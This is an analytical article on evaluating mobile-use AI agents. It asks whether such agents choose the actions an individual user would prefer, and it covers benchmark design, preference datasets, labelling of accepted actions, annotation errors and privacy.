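# Measuring whether a mobile-use agent chooses the action a particular user would pick

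## Why an action can complete the task and still be wrong for the user

A mobile-use agent is an AI system that operates the apps on a person's phone. Given a typed or spoken request, it reads the screen and taps, types and scrolls until it judges the task finished. Consumers can already use such agents. In *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, Singh (2026) describes leaving grocery shopping, food orders and rides to Google's Gemini assistant. Researchers have long measured whether agents like this finish their tasks, but that doesn't show whether an agent did a task the way its particular user would have wanted. Benchmarks for that, which are standard sets of test tasks with a scoring rule, appeared only in 2025.

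### What the agent sees and does

At each step, the agent has the user's request, the current screen and some record of its previous actions. The screen usually comes as a screenshot, sometimes with a text list of its buttons and fields. The agent then chooses one action from a short set. *FingerTip 20K* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives its agents nine actions: click, long click, type, scroll, back, home, recent apps, wait and finish. A click includes screen coordinates, and a typing action includes the text. The phone carries out the action, and the agent repeats the process with the new screen.

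A step is one screen and the one action taken on it. A trajectory is the sequence of steps from the request to the end of the task. Trajectories are fairly short. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares seven datasets, whose average trajectory lengths range from about 5 steps to about 15.

*KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "order me lunch", a request that leaves the agent to work out the app, diet, budget and payment method. Suppose a user called Mei has two delivery apps on her phone, a green one and a blue one. She would use the blue app to order mild beef noodles from the shop near her office and pay from her wallet balance. Her agent uses the green app to order spicy chicken from a restaurant across town and charges her credit card. Lunch arrives, so the agent has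 completed the task, but Mei would not have chosen that app, restaurant, dish or payment method.

On Mei's home screen, tapping either delivery app would help order lunch. The accepted-action list for a step holds every action that would help complete the task, regardless of who the user is. The user-aligned action is the one this user would take, which for Mei is tapping the blue app. A step is a choice step if its accepted-action list holds more than one action, because preference can't make a difference otherwise.

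### Offline and live testing

In offline testing, a human annotator first performs the task while software records every screen and action. The tester later shows the agent the recorded screens one by one and compares each action it proposes with the recorded one. *Android in the Wild* (Rawles and Li, 2023) supplied about 715,000 recordings for this purpose. When Qu and colleagues train agents on such recordings, they count a click as correct if it lands inside the box around the recorded target, a scroll if it goes in the same direction, and typed text if it is identical. They distinguish a type match (the agent and the annotator both chose to click) from an exact match, which also requires the right target.

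An offline test doesn't carry out the agent's actions on a phone. It shows the agent the next recorded screen, whatever the agent answers. Testing this way takes few resources and is exactly repeatable, but the agent never has to respond to the results of its own choices.

Live testing runs the agent on a real phone, or on an emulator that imitates one in software, and a program inspects the phone's state at the end. *AndroidWorld* (2024) is the most widely used platform of this kind, according to *VenusBench-Mobile* (2026), which builds on it. Scoring can be as blunt as in *APPSim-Bench* (2026), where an agent gets 1 if the goal condition holds and 0 if it does not. Any route to the goal counts. Writing the checks takes substantial engineering. *MobiBench* (Im, Jo and colleagues, 2025) counted 17,458 lines of checking code behind AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, and on commercial apps an update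 can silently break such checks.

A live test that checks for a placed order gives full marks if the agent orders the spicy chicken for Mei's lunch. In an offline test, the score depends on what the annotator did. If the annotator used the green app, an agent that taps the blue one scores zero at that step, even though the blue app is acceptable for anyone and is the one Mei wants.

A screen often allows more than one valid action. *A Survey on (M)LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2025) points out that annotators cannot foresee every path and that datasets usually hold just one. Im and colleagues had annotators list the valid actions on 4,173 screens, starting from candidates that language models proposed, and found an average of 2.95 per step. They then scored one agent on the same AndroidWorld tasks in several ways. Its success rate was 32.27% when human judges reviewed its live runs, 16.18% when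 it was compared with a single recorded path, and 33.97% when it was compared with the lists of valid actions.

So testers have good reason to accept more than one action. Im and colleagues use lists of acceptable actions, while *ElderBench* (2026) merges several recorded trajectories into a graph and accepts any path through it that reaches the end. Both methods make the test fairer to the agent, but they can't show whether it chose the meal Mei would pick, because the mild noodles and the spicy chicken now earn the same credit.

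### The argument for a user-specific test

The case for testing against a particular user has four premises:

1. Requests leave out details that the user cares about.
2. At many steps, more than one action would help to complete the request.
3. Users differ in which of those actions they would take.
4. A test with one recorded path credits only the annotator's choice, while a test with an accepted-action list or a check of the final state credits every workable choice alike.

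If all four hold, the usual tests cannot distinguish an agent that chooses as its user would from one that does not, so a second standard is needed. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) reach this conclusion in *Quick on the Uptake*. Their dataset, MobileIAR, labels each step with both the user's own action and a list of accepted actions.

The first premise, that users leave details out of their instructions, is the safest. *PersonalAlign* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that people talking to anyone who knows them leave out whatever recurs and expect the listener to fill it in. For example, "Book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", from *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), omits the restaurant's name, the time and the size of the party. Requiring users to spell out the app, the shop, the dish and the payment method would leave them doing most of the work of ordering lunch.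 Yang and colleagues make the same complaint about agents that need detailed instructions for everything.

The second premise is true as stated, but the average of 2.95 makes it look stronger than it is. Im and colleagues illustrate path diversity with a flight booking, where one can press the search button, type a destination into the search bar or use a shortcut for exploring trips. All of these can lead to the same flight. The average combines these alternatives with ones that change the result, such as which lunch the user gets, without showing how many there are of each.

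The third premise is empirical, and FingerTip 20K provides some support for it. In that dataset, action sequences for similar requests were more alike within age groups than across them.

The fourth premise holds by construction, but it matters more than it may seem to because annotators' choices are not neutral. Im and colleagues report that their annotators had trouble settling on one default action when several were plausible, and that recorded paths tend to be the shortest ones because people demonstrating a task go straight to the end. Qu and colleagues collected their recordings on dedicated test accounts, which is sensible for privacy, but a person ordering food on a test account isn't choosing something to eat. The resulting standard reflects the preferences of an unidentified annotator trying to finish quickly.

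The problem can also spread from testing into training. In *GUI-Libra*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a problem they call partial verifiability. Several actions may be correct at a step, but training on recordings rewards only the demonstrated one and treats the others as failures. They worry that this biases learning and makes offline scores a weak guide to live success. Such training would also push an agent towards the green app if the annotators happened to favour it.

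### Objections, and what would settle them

Much of what an agent does on a phone leaves no room for taste. Once Mei's noodles are in the basket, for example, there is only one checkout button to press. Lyu and colleagues offer some support for this at the level of whole requests. They took two months of phone records from 91 people, about 200 records each, and sorted requests into one-off intents, recurring preferences and routines. One-off intents dominated for most users, and the average user had around ten preference interactions. The labels cover only the last fifth of each person's records, or roughly 40 requests, so ten would be about a quarter of them. The method probably also undercounts preferences, because someone can have firm views about a thing they order only once, and their history won't show a pattern.

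Preferences may also affect only a few steps but still matter at those steps. When Lyu and colleagues removed the preference details from the instructions, agents chose the right type of action almost as often as before (a drop of about 3%), but their step success rate, measured against the user's own recorded actions, fell by about 20%. A cumulative score that weights early steps more heavily fell by about 45%. The agents still tapped when they should have, but they tapped the wrong thing, such as the wrong app, and the rest of the task then went wrong. The 45% drop partly reflects the chosen weights, so it does not measure harm to the user.

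Researchers could find out how often preference affects an action by giving several users the same request and the same screens, and recording the steps where their actions differ. If they differ at one step in fifty, an average over all steps will hardly reflect preference, so a user-specific score should cover only the steps where they differ.

I think the hardest objection to any step-by-step test is that users may not care which route the agent takes. This objection would not apply to a live test.

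Mei scrolls to the noodle shop because she knows where it sits in the list. An agent that finds it by typing the name departs from her habit, but she would probably never notice. A record of what someone does therefore can't establish which departures they would mind. Yang and colleagues allow for this in FingerTip 20K, where the agent should reflect the user's habits but need not repeat the user's action at every step.

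Acceptance data would show which differences matter to users better than action data would. Researchers could show users pairs of finished runs that differ in only one respect (the same dish ordered through different taps, the same dish from a different app, or a different dish) and ask which they would accept, or let them cancel with a small penalty. If changing the taps doesn't affect acceptance, the taps do not belong in the score.

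An agent that cannot place an order fails every user equally, so work on basic competence might do more good than work on Mei's taste in noodles. This concern was partly justified early in 2026. Even with complete instructions, the six agents that Lyu and colleagues tested matched the recorded action at only 24% to 30% of steps, although comparison with a single path understates how well agents perform. Separating failed tasks where the agent could not carry out the operation from those where it did so with the wrong choice would show which problem matters more. Recent results favour wrong choices as the explanation for strong agents' failures, since the best agent that Ning and colleagues tested in October 2026 met 91.6% of the criteria for carrying out operations but got only 47.7% of tasks fully right.

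### Result, means and route

The objection about routes has force against some preferences and none against others, so it helps to separate what a user may care about.

| | In Mei's lunch | Can a check of the phone's final state detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Mild beef noodles or spicy chicken | Yes, if the check covers the dish as well as the order |
| Means | Blue app or green app, wallet or credit card | Usually, from the order and payment records |
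| Route | Scrolling to the shop or searching for it | No |

A step-by-step comparison with Mei's own actions detects all of these and weights them equally. Suppose her trajectory has ten steps: open the blue app, scroll three times, tap the shop, tap the dish, add it to the basket, go to checkout, choose the wallet, and confirm. One agent copies every step except that it taps the wrong dish. It matches nine of the ten steps, but Mei gets a lunch she does not want. Another agent makes all her choices but prefers the search bar to scrolling. The test returns it to the recorded screen after each step, so it uses the search bar at all three scrolling steps and matches only seven, which gives it a lower score than the agent that ordered the wrong dish.

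A measure should state whether it covers the route, the means or the result, because published work uses the word "preference" for different things. In FingerTip 20K, it refers largely to the sequence of actions, which is mostly route. Lyu and colleagues include shopping on a favourite platform, which is means. Ning and colleagues check the restaurant, time and party size, which are results. An agent could do well on one of these and badly on another, so saying only that it "follows user preferences" would not show which kind it follows.

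These distinctions are not always clear. Choosing the blue app is a choice of means, but it also changes the result if that app delivers faster or charges less. Mei may even be indifferent between the apps and use the blue one only because the noodle shop is not on the green one. Her taps would be the same whether she preferred the blue app or only needed it to order from that shop.

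## Recording what a user prefers

To test whether an agent chooses as Mei would, researchers need evidence of her choices. They can ask her to demonstrate tasks for a study, log what she does in daily life, or have her fill in a questionnaire. They can also invent a user and write that user's preferences themselves. Most published datasets combine several of these methods.

### Demonstrations made for a study

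The most direct method is to give several people the same request and record what each does. Wu and colleagues did this in the first round of work on MobileIAR. Nine annotators, four working in English and five in Chinese, worked independently on their own phones. Each recorded 15 trajectories in each of seven areas: food, travel, chat, video, shopping, search and music. This gave 945 instructions and 7,310 screenshots. In each area, the agent learns from five of a person's trajectories and is tested on the other ten.

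Demonstrations like these are easy to compare because if two people get the same request and act differently, its wording can't explain the difference. Daily logs rarely allow this comparison, since two people seldom want the same thing from the same app. Demonstrations also let the researchers choose which situations to cover instead of waiting for them to come up.

As with recordings made on test accounts, the weakness is that annotators carry out tasks they don't actually need done. Wu and colleagues also encouraged their annotators to complete tasks in ways that would highlight their personal preferences. Someone who normally opens whichever delivery app is nearest might respond by always using the same one and always sorting by distance. This would exaggerate the differences between users and make each user more consistent than in ordinary life, since the same person would act out the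 same preferences in both the example and test trajectories. An agent would then gain more from reading the examples than it would from a real history.

The encouragement is still defensible, because a test of whether agents can follow preferences needs steps that show a user's taste, and with only 15 trajectories per area, unprompted behaviour might include very few of them. MobileIAR is therefore better suited to testing whether an agent can follow a clearly displayed preference than to estimating how often preferences matter. Giving half of the annotators the same requests without the encouragement would have shown how much difference it made.

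Demonstrations also take people a lot of time. Wu and colleagues describe adding users through crowdsourcing as costly and slow, and they stopped at nine users.

### Actions recorded in daily life

To capture things people really wanted to do, Yang and colleagues recruited 95 Android users for FingerTip 20K, who installed a recording app on the phones they already used. When a user wanted to do something on the phone, they opened the recording app, wrote down the intent in one sentence and selected the kind of place they were in, such as home, office or shopping mall. They then switched to the app they needed and did what they had described. The recording app uploaded the screenshots, the actions and a text description of the elements on each screen.

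Each user did this for a month and could upload at most 12 records a day. The final dataset has 21,437 records, or episodes, from 506 apps. That is about 226 records per user, or seven to eight a day. Users decided which moments to record, so the dataset probably underrepresents things they did in a hurry or didn't want others to see.

When a user writes down their intent before the first tap, nobody has to guess later what they were trying to do, and they can't adjust the goal to fit what happened. But writing it first may also make them choose earlier than they otherwise would. Once Mei has written "order mild beef noodles in the blue app", she has little reason to look at the green app.

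Yang and colleagues also told users to describe their intents clearly, avoid redundant operations and not go too fast. This is sensible for getting clean recordings, but it discourages users from comparing options and changing their minds, which can be good evidence of preference. If Mei opens the green app, looks at the delivery fee and leaves for the blue one, she reveals more than if she goes straight to the blue one. Neither dataset shows quite what people do when left alone, because FingerTip's instructions encourage tidy, efficient behaviour and MobileIAR's encourage distinctive behaviour.

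A continuous record can preserve a user's detours. *Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses logs that a major smartphone manufacturer collected from 90 people between 1 March and 29 April 2024. Participants switched on a recorder and then used their phones normally. Whenever they changed apps, a dialog box prompted them to describe briefly what they wanted to do in the new one. The recorder then saved screenshots and actions until they changed apps again or stopped recording. Each recording therefore contains a participant's stated intentions in order, with the actions for each.

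Such a recording could include Mei's visit to the green app before her order in the blue one. The recorder starts a new intention at every change of app, so a researcher would have to join two intentions to see a single decision about lunch. The dialog box may also change behaviour, since someone who has to explain each change of app may make fewer of them. The record is continuous only while the recorder is on. The real part of the dataset has 13,149 intentions, or 146 per person over the 60 days. That is between two and three a day, which can't be everything these people did on their phones.

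Asking people what they want annoys them, so it would be convenient to infer it from their actions. Yan and colleagues tested this by having language models divide streams of actions into separate intentions and describe each one. After training on the dataset, the best models placed every boundary correctly on the main test set, but their descriptions scored only about 0.5 for similarity in meaning to the reference descriptions, where 1 is the closest match. The researchers then examined 100 correctly divided recordings and found that the worst-matching descriptions were mostly too general or left out details, such as the app or the item. These details matter most for measuring preference. "Ordered lunch" may correctly describe what Mei did, but it doesn't show which app or food she prefers, so asking her through a dialog box is probably worth the annoyance.

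### Questionnaires, profiles and invented users

A user can fill in a questionnaire in minutes, whereas a log takes weeks to collect. A questionnaire can also capture things that no log contains, such as an allergy, a restaurant Mei refuses to go back to, or her reason for using the blue app. However, the answers tend to be more general than the choices a user makes on a phone. If Mei writes "I prefer mild food", we still don't know what she would order if the mild noodles cost twice as much as the spicy chicken. People can also be wrong about their own habits.

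In the published example, a FingerTip profile lists the user's sex, age, occupation, address, marital status and phone brand. The questionnaire did not ask about tastes, so the profile of a single 20-year-old student in Beijing with a Huawei phone gives an agent little help in choosing that student's lunch.

Researchers can instead have a language model write the profile from a user's record. Yan and colleagues did this with DeepSeek-R1. In the prompt, they warned that merging too many habits produces a description that fits almost anyone, while merging too few hides the main patterns. They then gave the profiles to five models to predict a user's next intention. All five predicted the intention's category more accurately with the profiles, one improving from 53.07% to 55.5%, but the profiles made little consistent difference to how well the models described the intention itself. Yan and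 colleagues suggest that a profile may convey that someone likes to open shopping apps without conveying that they like to buy women's jeans. They had trained four of the models without profiles, so the test may understate how much profiles can help. Still, a profile written from a log can't contain more information about the user than the log does. If Mei used the blue app for its discounts and the model interpreted this as loyalty, her profile will include that mistake.

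With an invented user, researchers can write the preferences first and then build a history to match. They know the right answer for certain, can include rare or conflicting preferences, and don't expose anyone's private life. But they can't check the history against a real person's choices.

Wu and colleagues expanded MobileIAR from nine human annotators to 40 users by adding 31 virtual ones. For each virtual user, a language model wrote a profile covering nationality, age, gender, occupation, city and preferences. It then matched each area and app in the profile to the annotator who behaved most similarly, and the virtual user received rewritten versions of that annotator's trajectories. The virtual users account for 3,249 of the dataset's 4,194 instructions. All the screenshots come from real phones, but a virtual user can only recombine choices that the nine annotators made. Three people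 reviewed 15 of the virtual users and rated them 4.3 out of 5 on average. Wu and colleagues take this as confirmation that the behaviour fits the profiles, but it doesn't establish that a real person with such a profile would behave that way.

Yan and colleagues generated the actions as well. A language model wrote intentions for real or invented profiles, and a phone-operating model called UI-TARS-1.5-7B carried them out on emulators. Because UI-TARS chose the taps, they are not evidence of which route or means a person would choose. Yan and colleagues use the generated trajectories only for training and take all their test data from real participants.

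Their quality check may also have made the invented users too consistent, since real people sometimes act out of character. They had a model reconstruct the profile from each generated sequence of intentions and discarded the sequence if the result was not similar enough to the original profile, which removed about 7% of the generated intentions. Ten students rated small samples for realism without knowing their origin. Real trajectories averaged 4.19 out of 5, generated ones for real profiles 3.91, and generated ones for invented profiles 3.55.

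### From a record to a preference label

A log of Mei's phone does not come with her preferences marked. Someone has to decide which of her requests reflect a lasting preference and which were one-offs. Lyu and colleagues did this with FingerTip's records to create AndroidIntent, the dataset behind *PersonalAlign*. They describe the records as covering two months, although Yang and colleagues asked each user to record for only one. The labelling worked as follows:

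1. They put each user's records in chronological order. The first 80% became the history, and the last 20% supplied the requests to label and test.
2. For each test request, they used an embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that a computer can compare meanings. They found the ten most similar requests in the user's history and averaged their similarity to the new one.
3. They measured how much those ten requests varied in time of day and kind of place, relative to the new one. The measure was entropy, which is zero if the ten all differ from the new request in the same way and rises as they become more scattered.
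4. They combined the similarity and the two entropies into one score. Over all users, the scores formed three overlapping humps, which they interpreted as one-off intents, preferences and routines. They used the humps to select candidates, with slightly widened ranges to include borderline cases.
5. Student annotators compared each candidate with the user's most relevant past records and decided which of the three types it was.
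6. For each preference, a student chose a vague instruction from several that a GPT model had written, or wrote a new one. The aim was to pick what the user would most likely say.

This produced 775 preference requests and 215 routines. Splitting the records by date was a good decision, because a random split would let an agent see choices that the user made after the one in the test. However, the date split assumes that preferences last. If Mei stopped liking noodles in the final week, her earlier choices would point to the wrong lunch.

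The score in the fourth step has a problem. With the weights that Lyu and colleagues report, and before they rescale it, the printed formula comes to:

Score = similarity + 0.1 × time entropy + 0.1 × place entropy

They explain that lower entropy means more stable behaviour, making a request more suitable for a proactive suggestion. But the formula adds entropy, so irregular behaviour raises the score. Suppose Mei's noodle order has an average similarity of 0.80 to ten earlier orders, all placed at noon in the office. Both entropies are zero, so the score is 0.80. Now suppose another request is just as similar to ten earlier ones, but she made those at ten different hours and in ten different kinds of place. With 24 hours and FingerTip's 12 standard place categories, the time term adds about 0.07 and the place term about 0.09, for a score of 0.97. This request now ranks above the noodle order,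 although higher scores should indicate routines. Subtracting the entropies would lower its score to about 0.63 and rank the noodle order first.

This could be a misprint, or the code may convert entropy into a measure of stability before adding it. The second explanation is plausible because Lyu and colleagues add a term they call "state stability" in a later formula. If the code does match the printed score, the small weights and the students' checks would limit the error. But the students reviewed only the candidates that passed the filter, so they could not recover a regular habit that had scored too low.

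A more basic limitation is that the students were judging the preferences of people they didn't know. They could count how often Mei had ordered noodles, but they couldn't tell whether she would mind getting something else. Independent annotators cross-checked the labels over several rounds. Agreement between them would suggest that the labelling rules are clear, but not that Mei would agree with the labels.

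The vague instructions reflect the users even less closely. Yang and colleagues had asked FingerTip's users to avoid oversimplified or ambiguous wording, so the records contain little evidence of how these people shorten their requests when they expect someone to understand. The users could have supplied that evidence, and at least the original team could reach them, since it went back to some of them to have them rate agents' runs.

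### Why a tap is weak evidence of preference

AndroidIntent relies on repetition to identify preferences. Lyu and colleagues also compare their agent with a method in which a language model summarises the user's history. The model is prompted to infer a preference when the user opens one app much more often for a task than others that seem interchangeable. Repetition is a reasonable first guess at preference, but someone might keep tapping the same thing for other reasons.

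| Other cause | Example from Mei's lunch | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Default | The app has already selected her wallet at checkout | Preselect the credit card and see whether she changes it |
| Ranking | The noodle shop is at the top of the list | Move it further down |
| Discount | The blue app has free delivery this month | Repeat the request after the offer ends |
| Availability | The green app doesn't list the noodle shop | Add the shop to the green app, or ask her |
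| Accident | She touches an advertisement while scrolling | See whether she goes straight back |

More data helps with accidents, which rarely repeat, but it doesn't help much with the rest. If the wallet is always the default, Mei's thirtieth payment from it is no better evidence of her preference than her third. Repetition may even create the pattern, because an app that lists previous orders first will keep showing Mei the noodle shop, whatever her original reason for choosing it. Rewards could also create routines. Sign-ins make up 14.6% of the routines in AndroidIntent, and if an app gives points for signing in every day, its users may be signing in just for the points.

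The user-aligned action for a screen is the one the user would pick, whatever the reason, but the reason matters when an agent applies the user's history to a different screen. Suppose Mei would tap the blue app because it offers free delivery. An agent that concludes she likes the blue app and one that concludes she avoids delivery fees will get the same score on screens where the blue app has that offer. If the offer moves to the green app, only the second agent will choose correctly.

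Accidental actions, by contrast, make the label itself wrong. Yang and colleagues left typing errors and accidental touches on advertisements in FingerTip, reasoning that a robust agent has to cope with them. That is fair for training, but in a step-by-step comparison with the user's actions, an agent would lose a point for not touching the advertisement.

Screenshots partly solve this problem. They show the prices, the order of the list and the preselected payment method, so researchers could compare Mei's choices on days when these differed. They don't show what was further down the list. Where conditions never vary on their own, researchers would have to vary them on purpose, as in the last column of the table. MobileIAR, FingerTip and Act2Intention did not do this, so their recordings are stronger evidence of what users did than of what they preferred.

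### Privacy

The recordings that are most informative about someone's preferences also tend to expose the most private information. A screenshot of Mei's checkout page may show her address and phone number, and a screenshot of a chat shows messages from people who never joined the study. Each FingerTip record also carries a timestamp, the kind of place the user was in and an ID that links to their profile. Yang and colleagues warn that small visual details can identify people even in anonymised screenshots. They add that an attacker with access to such an agent could piece together a user's contacts, locations and sensitive habits.

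To protect privacy, the researchers told participants how they expected to use the data, had them sign an agreement and instructed them not to upload private information. The recorder worked only when participants opened it, and they could view or delete their uploads at any time. The researchers then inspected the records manually and removed those that obviously exposed something private. A vision-language model, Qwen-VL-Max, also examined the first and last screenshots of each record, and people reviewed the ones it flagged. But the average record has about 11 steps, so the model checked less than a fifth of the screenshots. In a lunch order, the address and payment details usually appear between those two screenshots, where only the manual inspection could catch them.

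For Act2Intention, the manufacturer obtained explicit consent, informed participants of the privacy risks and removed sensitive information before sharing the logs. The manufacturer's own ethics board reviewed the collection. Yan and colleagues did not receive details of how the company recruited or paid participants, or how participants could withdraw. Outside researchers therefore can't judge how free people were to refuse or withdraw.

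The right to delete also becomes weaker once a dataset is public. Lyu and colleagues built AndroidIntent from the published FingerTip records, and deleting a record from the original server does not remove it from copies like this one. They rely on the consent that participants gave Yang and colleagues, and state that they introduced no additional personal information. That is true of the raw data, but a label that marks something as a person's routine at a certain time and place is a new statement about that person, who did not upload it.

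Removing private material also limits what a test can measure. Blurring Mei's street address loses little, but asking people not to upload anything private is likely to exclude many payments, medical appointments and personal messages. A wrong choice in these tasks could upset the user far more than a wrong lunch order. Lyu and colleagues and Yan and colleagues both point to federated learning, in which models learn from data that stays on each person's phone. A test could similarly compare the agent's choices with Mei's on her own phone and send out only the score. It could then include private tasks, but nobody else could check the labels.

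## Labelling the user's own action and every acceptable action

Scoring an agent against both Mei's choice and the task requires two labels for every screen, the user-aligned action and the list of accepted actions. Wu and colleagues made these labels for MobileIAR in two rounds.

### MobileIAR's two rounds

1. Round one produced the nine annotators' recordings. Whatever an annotator did on a screen became the user-aligned action for that screen.
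2. In round two, groups of three annotators went through the recorded screens and listed, from scratch, every action that would also serve the request. The union of the three lists became the accepted-action list, so an action needed only one of the three to think of it.

The recordings cover 16 apps and divide as follows:

9 users × 7 areas × (5 demonstrations + 10 test requests) = 315 + 630 = 945 instructions

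Only the test trajectories need both labels, because nobody scores the agent on the demonstrations. At nearly eight screenshots per trajectory, the test set still has roughly 4,900 screens. If three people each list the acceptable actions for every screen, they will produce nearly 15,000 lists. A labelling mistake on one screen can also affect other trajectories, because MobileIAR's virtual users received rewritten versions of the same trajectories.

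Wu and colleagues used a version of round one that took less work when they adapted an existing set of recordings, OS-Kairos. Instead of carrying out requests on their own phones, different annotators looked at a screenshot and a request and marked what they would do. This lets researchers compare several people on exactly the same screen, which recordings from separate phones rarely allow. But the annotators were choosing what to tap on someone else's phone, with that person's apps and past orders on it, so Mei might mark the green app only because the blue one isn't installed.

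### Listing from scratch or checking suggestions

It is easier to recognise an acceptable action than to think of all of them. In pilot studies, Im and colleagues found that annotators identified more valid actions when they started from a set of candidates, and that they were good at rejecting the wrong ones, so the lists began with suggestions from language models. Annotators then added missing actions and removed wrong ones. Three people independently checked each step, and a majority vote decided the final list. *OpenCUA* (2025), which covers desktop computers, has hand-made lists of several valid actions for each step of 100 tasks. Its offline scores correlate strongly with live results, so hand-made lists can work.

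The choice between a union and a majority vote matters a lot. Suppose three annotators work independently, and each has a 60% chance of listing a particular valid action and a 5% chance of listing a particular wrong one.

| | Valid action gets on the list | Wrong action gets on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Union: at least one annotator lists it | 93.6% | 14.3% |
| Majority: at least two annotators list it | 64.8% | 0.7% |

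A union suits MobileIAR's method because an annotator who leaves out an action may not have thought of it. Im and colleagues showed their annotators the action and let them reject it, so a majority vote suits their method. The two can be combined by having three people list actions from scratch and three others vote on the union. This takes more annotation work but would remove most of the wrong actions that a union lets in.

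The figures in the table are accurate only if the three annotators miss actions independently of one another. If they work together, or all know the app in the same way, they will tend to overlook the same shortcut, and the union of their labels will be less complete than calculated. Showing them all the same suggestions from a language model creates a similar risk.

### Should the user make both labels?

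In the August 2025 version of MobileIAR, users labelled both their own action and the list of acceptable actions. The list included the user's own action by definition, so any agent action that matched it also counted as acceptable. In the current version, other people make the list separately.

There are good reasons for Mei to list the acceptable actions herself, as in the older arrangement. She knows which of her apps work, whether her wallet has money in it and what the unlabelled icon in the corner does. She can also list the alternatives while the task is still fresh in her mind. But her preferences can affect a list that should hold for any user. If she dislikes the green app, she may not think to list it. An agent that opens the green app would then appear unable to order lunch, when it had only misjudged her preference.

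Automatically counting the user's own action as acceptable also hides the user's mistakes. If Mei taps an advertisement by accident while ordering lunch, that tap is labelled as both her preferred action and an acceptable one.

Making the list separately avoids both problems. Three people who don't share Mei's dislike of the green app will probably list it, and they are unlikely to list the advertisement. However, they may miss an action that only she knows, such as tapping a small icon that reorders her last meal. Unless someone adds her action to the list, an agent can match Mei and still fail the general standard. If this happened at three steps in every hundred, a perfect copy of Mei would score 100% against her own labels but 97% against the accepted-action lists.

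The current arrangement is better for measuring preference because the comparison needs one standard that doesn't come from the user. However, someone also has to compare the two labels and look into every mismatch.

### Mei's lunch with both labels

Suppose Mei's request is "order me lunch", and the following are five of the screens from her recording.

| Screen | User-aligned action | Accepted-action list |
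|---|---|---|
| 1. Home screen | Tap the blue app | Tap the blue app; tap the green app |
| 2. Restaurants in the blue app | Tap the noodle shop | Tap the noodle shop; tap any other open restaurant; tap the search bar; scroll down |
| 3. Page for mild beef noodles | Tap the plus sign | Tap the plus sign; tap "Add to basket" |
| 4. Basket | Tap "Checkout" | Tap "Checkout" |
| 5. Payment | Tap the wallet | Tap the wallet; tap the credit card |

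The basket screen has only one acceptable action, so the two labels are the same and the screen can't be used to test whether the agent picks the actions Mei would pick. The home and payment screens are choice steps, where tapping the green app or the credit card is acceptable but isn't what she would do.

The restaurant screen is also a choice step, but its list of acceptable actions doesn't distinguish choosing another restaurant, which changes the result, from using the search bar, which changes only the route.

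On the noodle page, the plus sign and the "Add to basket" button both put one portion in the basket. Under the definition used so far, this is a choice step because the list of acceptable actions has two entries, even though Mei has no reason to prefer either. Labellers should merge actions that have the same effect before counting choices. After merging, this screen has one acceptable action, like the basket screen.

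The lists also depend on the wording of the request. If Mei had asked for mild beef noodles from the blue app, the green app would no longer be acceptable on the home screen, and most of the restaurants would no longer be acceptable on the second screen. Annotators therefore need to see the same wording as the agent. Researchers can easily get this wrong if they edit the requests later. For one comparison, Wu and colleagues made all the requests vaguer. A vaguer request usually allows more actions, so a list made for the original wording would be too short unless someone extended it.

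### Errors in the accepted-action list

Labelling errors are common even in datasets that ask for only one action per step. In AndroidControl, a widely used collection of recorded phone tasks, Yang and colleagues (*GUI-Libra*) put the rate of errors in action types or coordinates at about 20%. Leung, Xi and Zuo (2025), in *AndroidControl-Curated*, estimate that about 30% of the benchmark is flawed. They also report wrong labels in 37.63% of samples, unclear tasks in 24.13% and several valid actions in 8.12%. Those shares add up to about 70%, which is inconsistent with 30% if both describe the whole benchmark. The larger figures may refer only to the tasks they had flagged as suspicious. Either way, it would be unwise to assume that a more complicated labelling scheme has produced clean labels.

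An incomplete list of acceptable actions is probably the most common fault in a scheme like MobileIAR's, because the restaurant screen alone might show eight places to tap. A label with only one recorded path is the extreme case. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) cites an agent whose success rate rose from 12% against recorded paths to 36% in live testing. In a test that uses lists, several capable agents choosing the same unlisted action is a sign of this error.

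Leung and colleagues used this to search for bad labels. They ran three strong agents and flagged every task that all of them failed, assuming that the task was more likely to be at fault than all three agents. A language model then proposed a cause and a correction for each flagged task, and human experts reviewed a large random sample of the proposals. In one case, the task was to look for a venison goulash recipe, and the recorded action was typing the text. The corrected version also accepts a tap on the search bar.

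Reviewing only the tasks that all three agents failed is an efficient way to find missing actions, but it creates a bias because the corrections can only raise those agents' scores. Wrong actions stay on the list and still earn credit. Reviewers should also check a random sample of steps that the agents passed.

This method should not be used to correct the user-aligned action. If three agents tap the green app and Mei taps the blue one, her label may still be accurate. Agents trained on similar data may share an idea of what most people want, and the test is meant to measure how Mei differs from it.

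The annotators' own lists can show roughly how much is missing, using a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose that, over a batch of screens, one annotator lists 40 valid actions and another lists 36, with 30 on both lists. The second annotator found 30 of the first one's 40, or three quarters. If that annotator finds three quarters of everything, the true total is:

40 × 36 / 30 = 48

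Together the two annotators found 46 actions, so about two are missing. This estimate assumes the annotators work independently and all actions are equally easy to notice. In practice, both will notice a big button and may miss a small icon, so the real number missing is likely higher.

Researchers usually report agreement between annotators as a check on labels, but agreement can be misleadingly high when most elements on a screen are invalid. Im and colleagues counted an average of about 37 interface elements and three valid actions per screen. If two annotators each mark three elements as valid and have none in common, they still agree that the other 31 are invalid, which gives an agreement rate of 84%. The useful figure is the share of actions marked valid by at least one annotator that both marked, which is zero in this example.

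Low overlap between annotators can be harmless when they are listing acceptable actions, because one may be filling gaps left by another. It is more worrying when people vote on a finished list, because then they have seen the same action and disagree about whether it helps. A benchmark should report overlap at both stages. Wu and colleagues report neither figure for MobileIAR. Im and colleagues report 93.01% agreement, but their judges were deciding whether an agent's whole run had succeeded, rather than which actions belong on a list.

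A list that lacks the user's own action is much easier to find, because a computer can compare the two labels for every screen. For each mismatch, the annotators should decide whether the user's action would help complete the request, and the user should say whether it was intended. If Mei meant to tap the reorder icon, that action belongs on the list. If she touched an advertisement by mistake, the screen needs a new user-aligned action or should be left out of the test. Adding her action automatically would remove the mismatch without establishing whether she meant it. The number of mismatches is also worth publishing, because it is easy to count and indicates how well the lists cover what real users do.

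### Errors in the user's label

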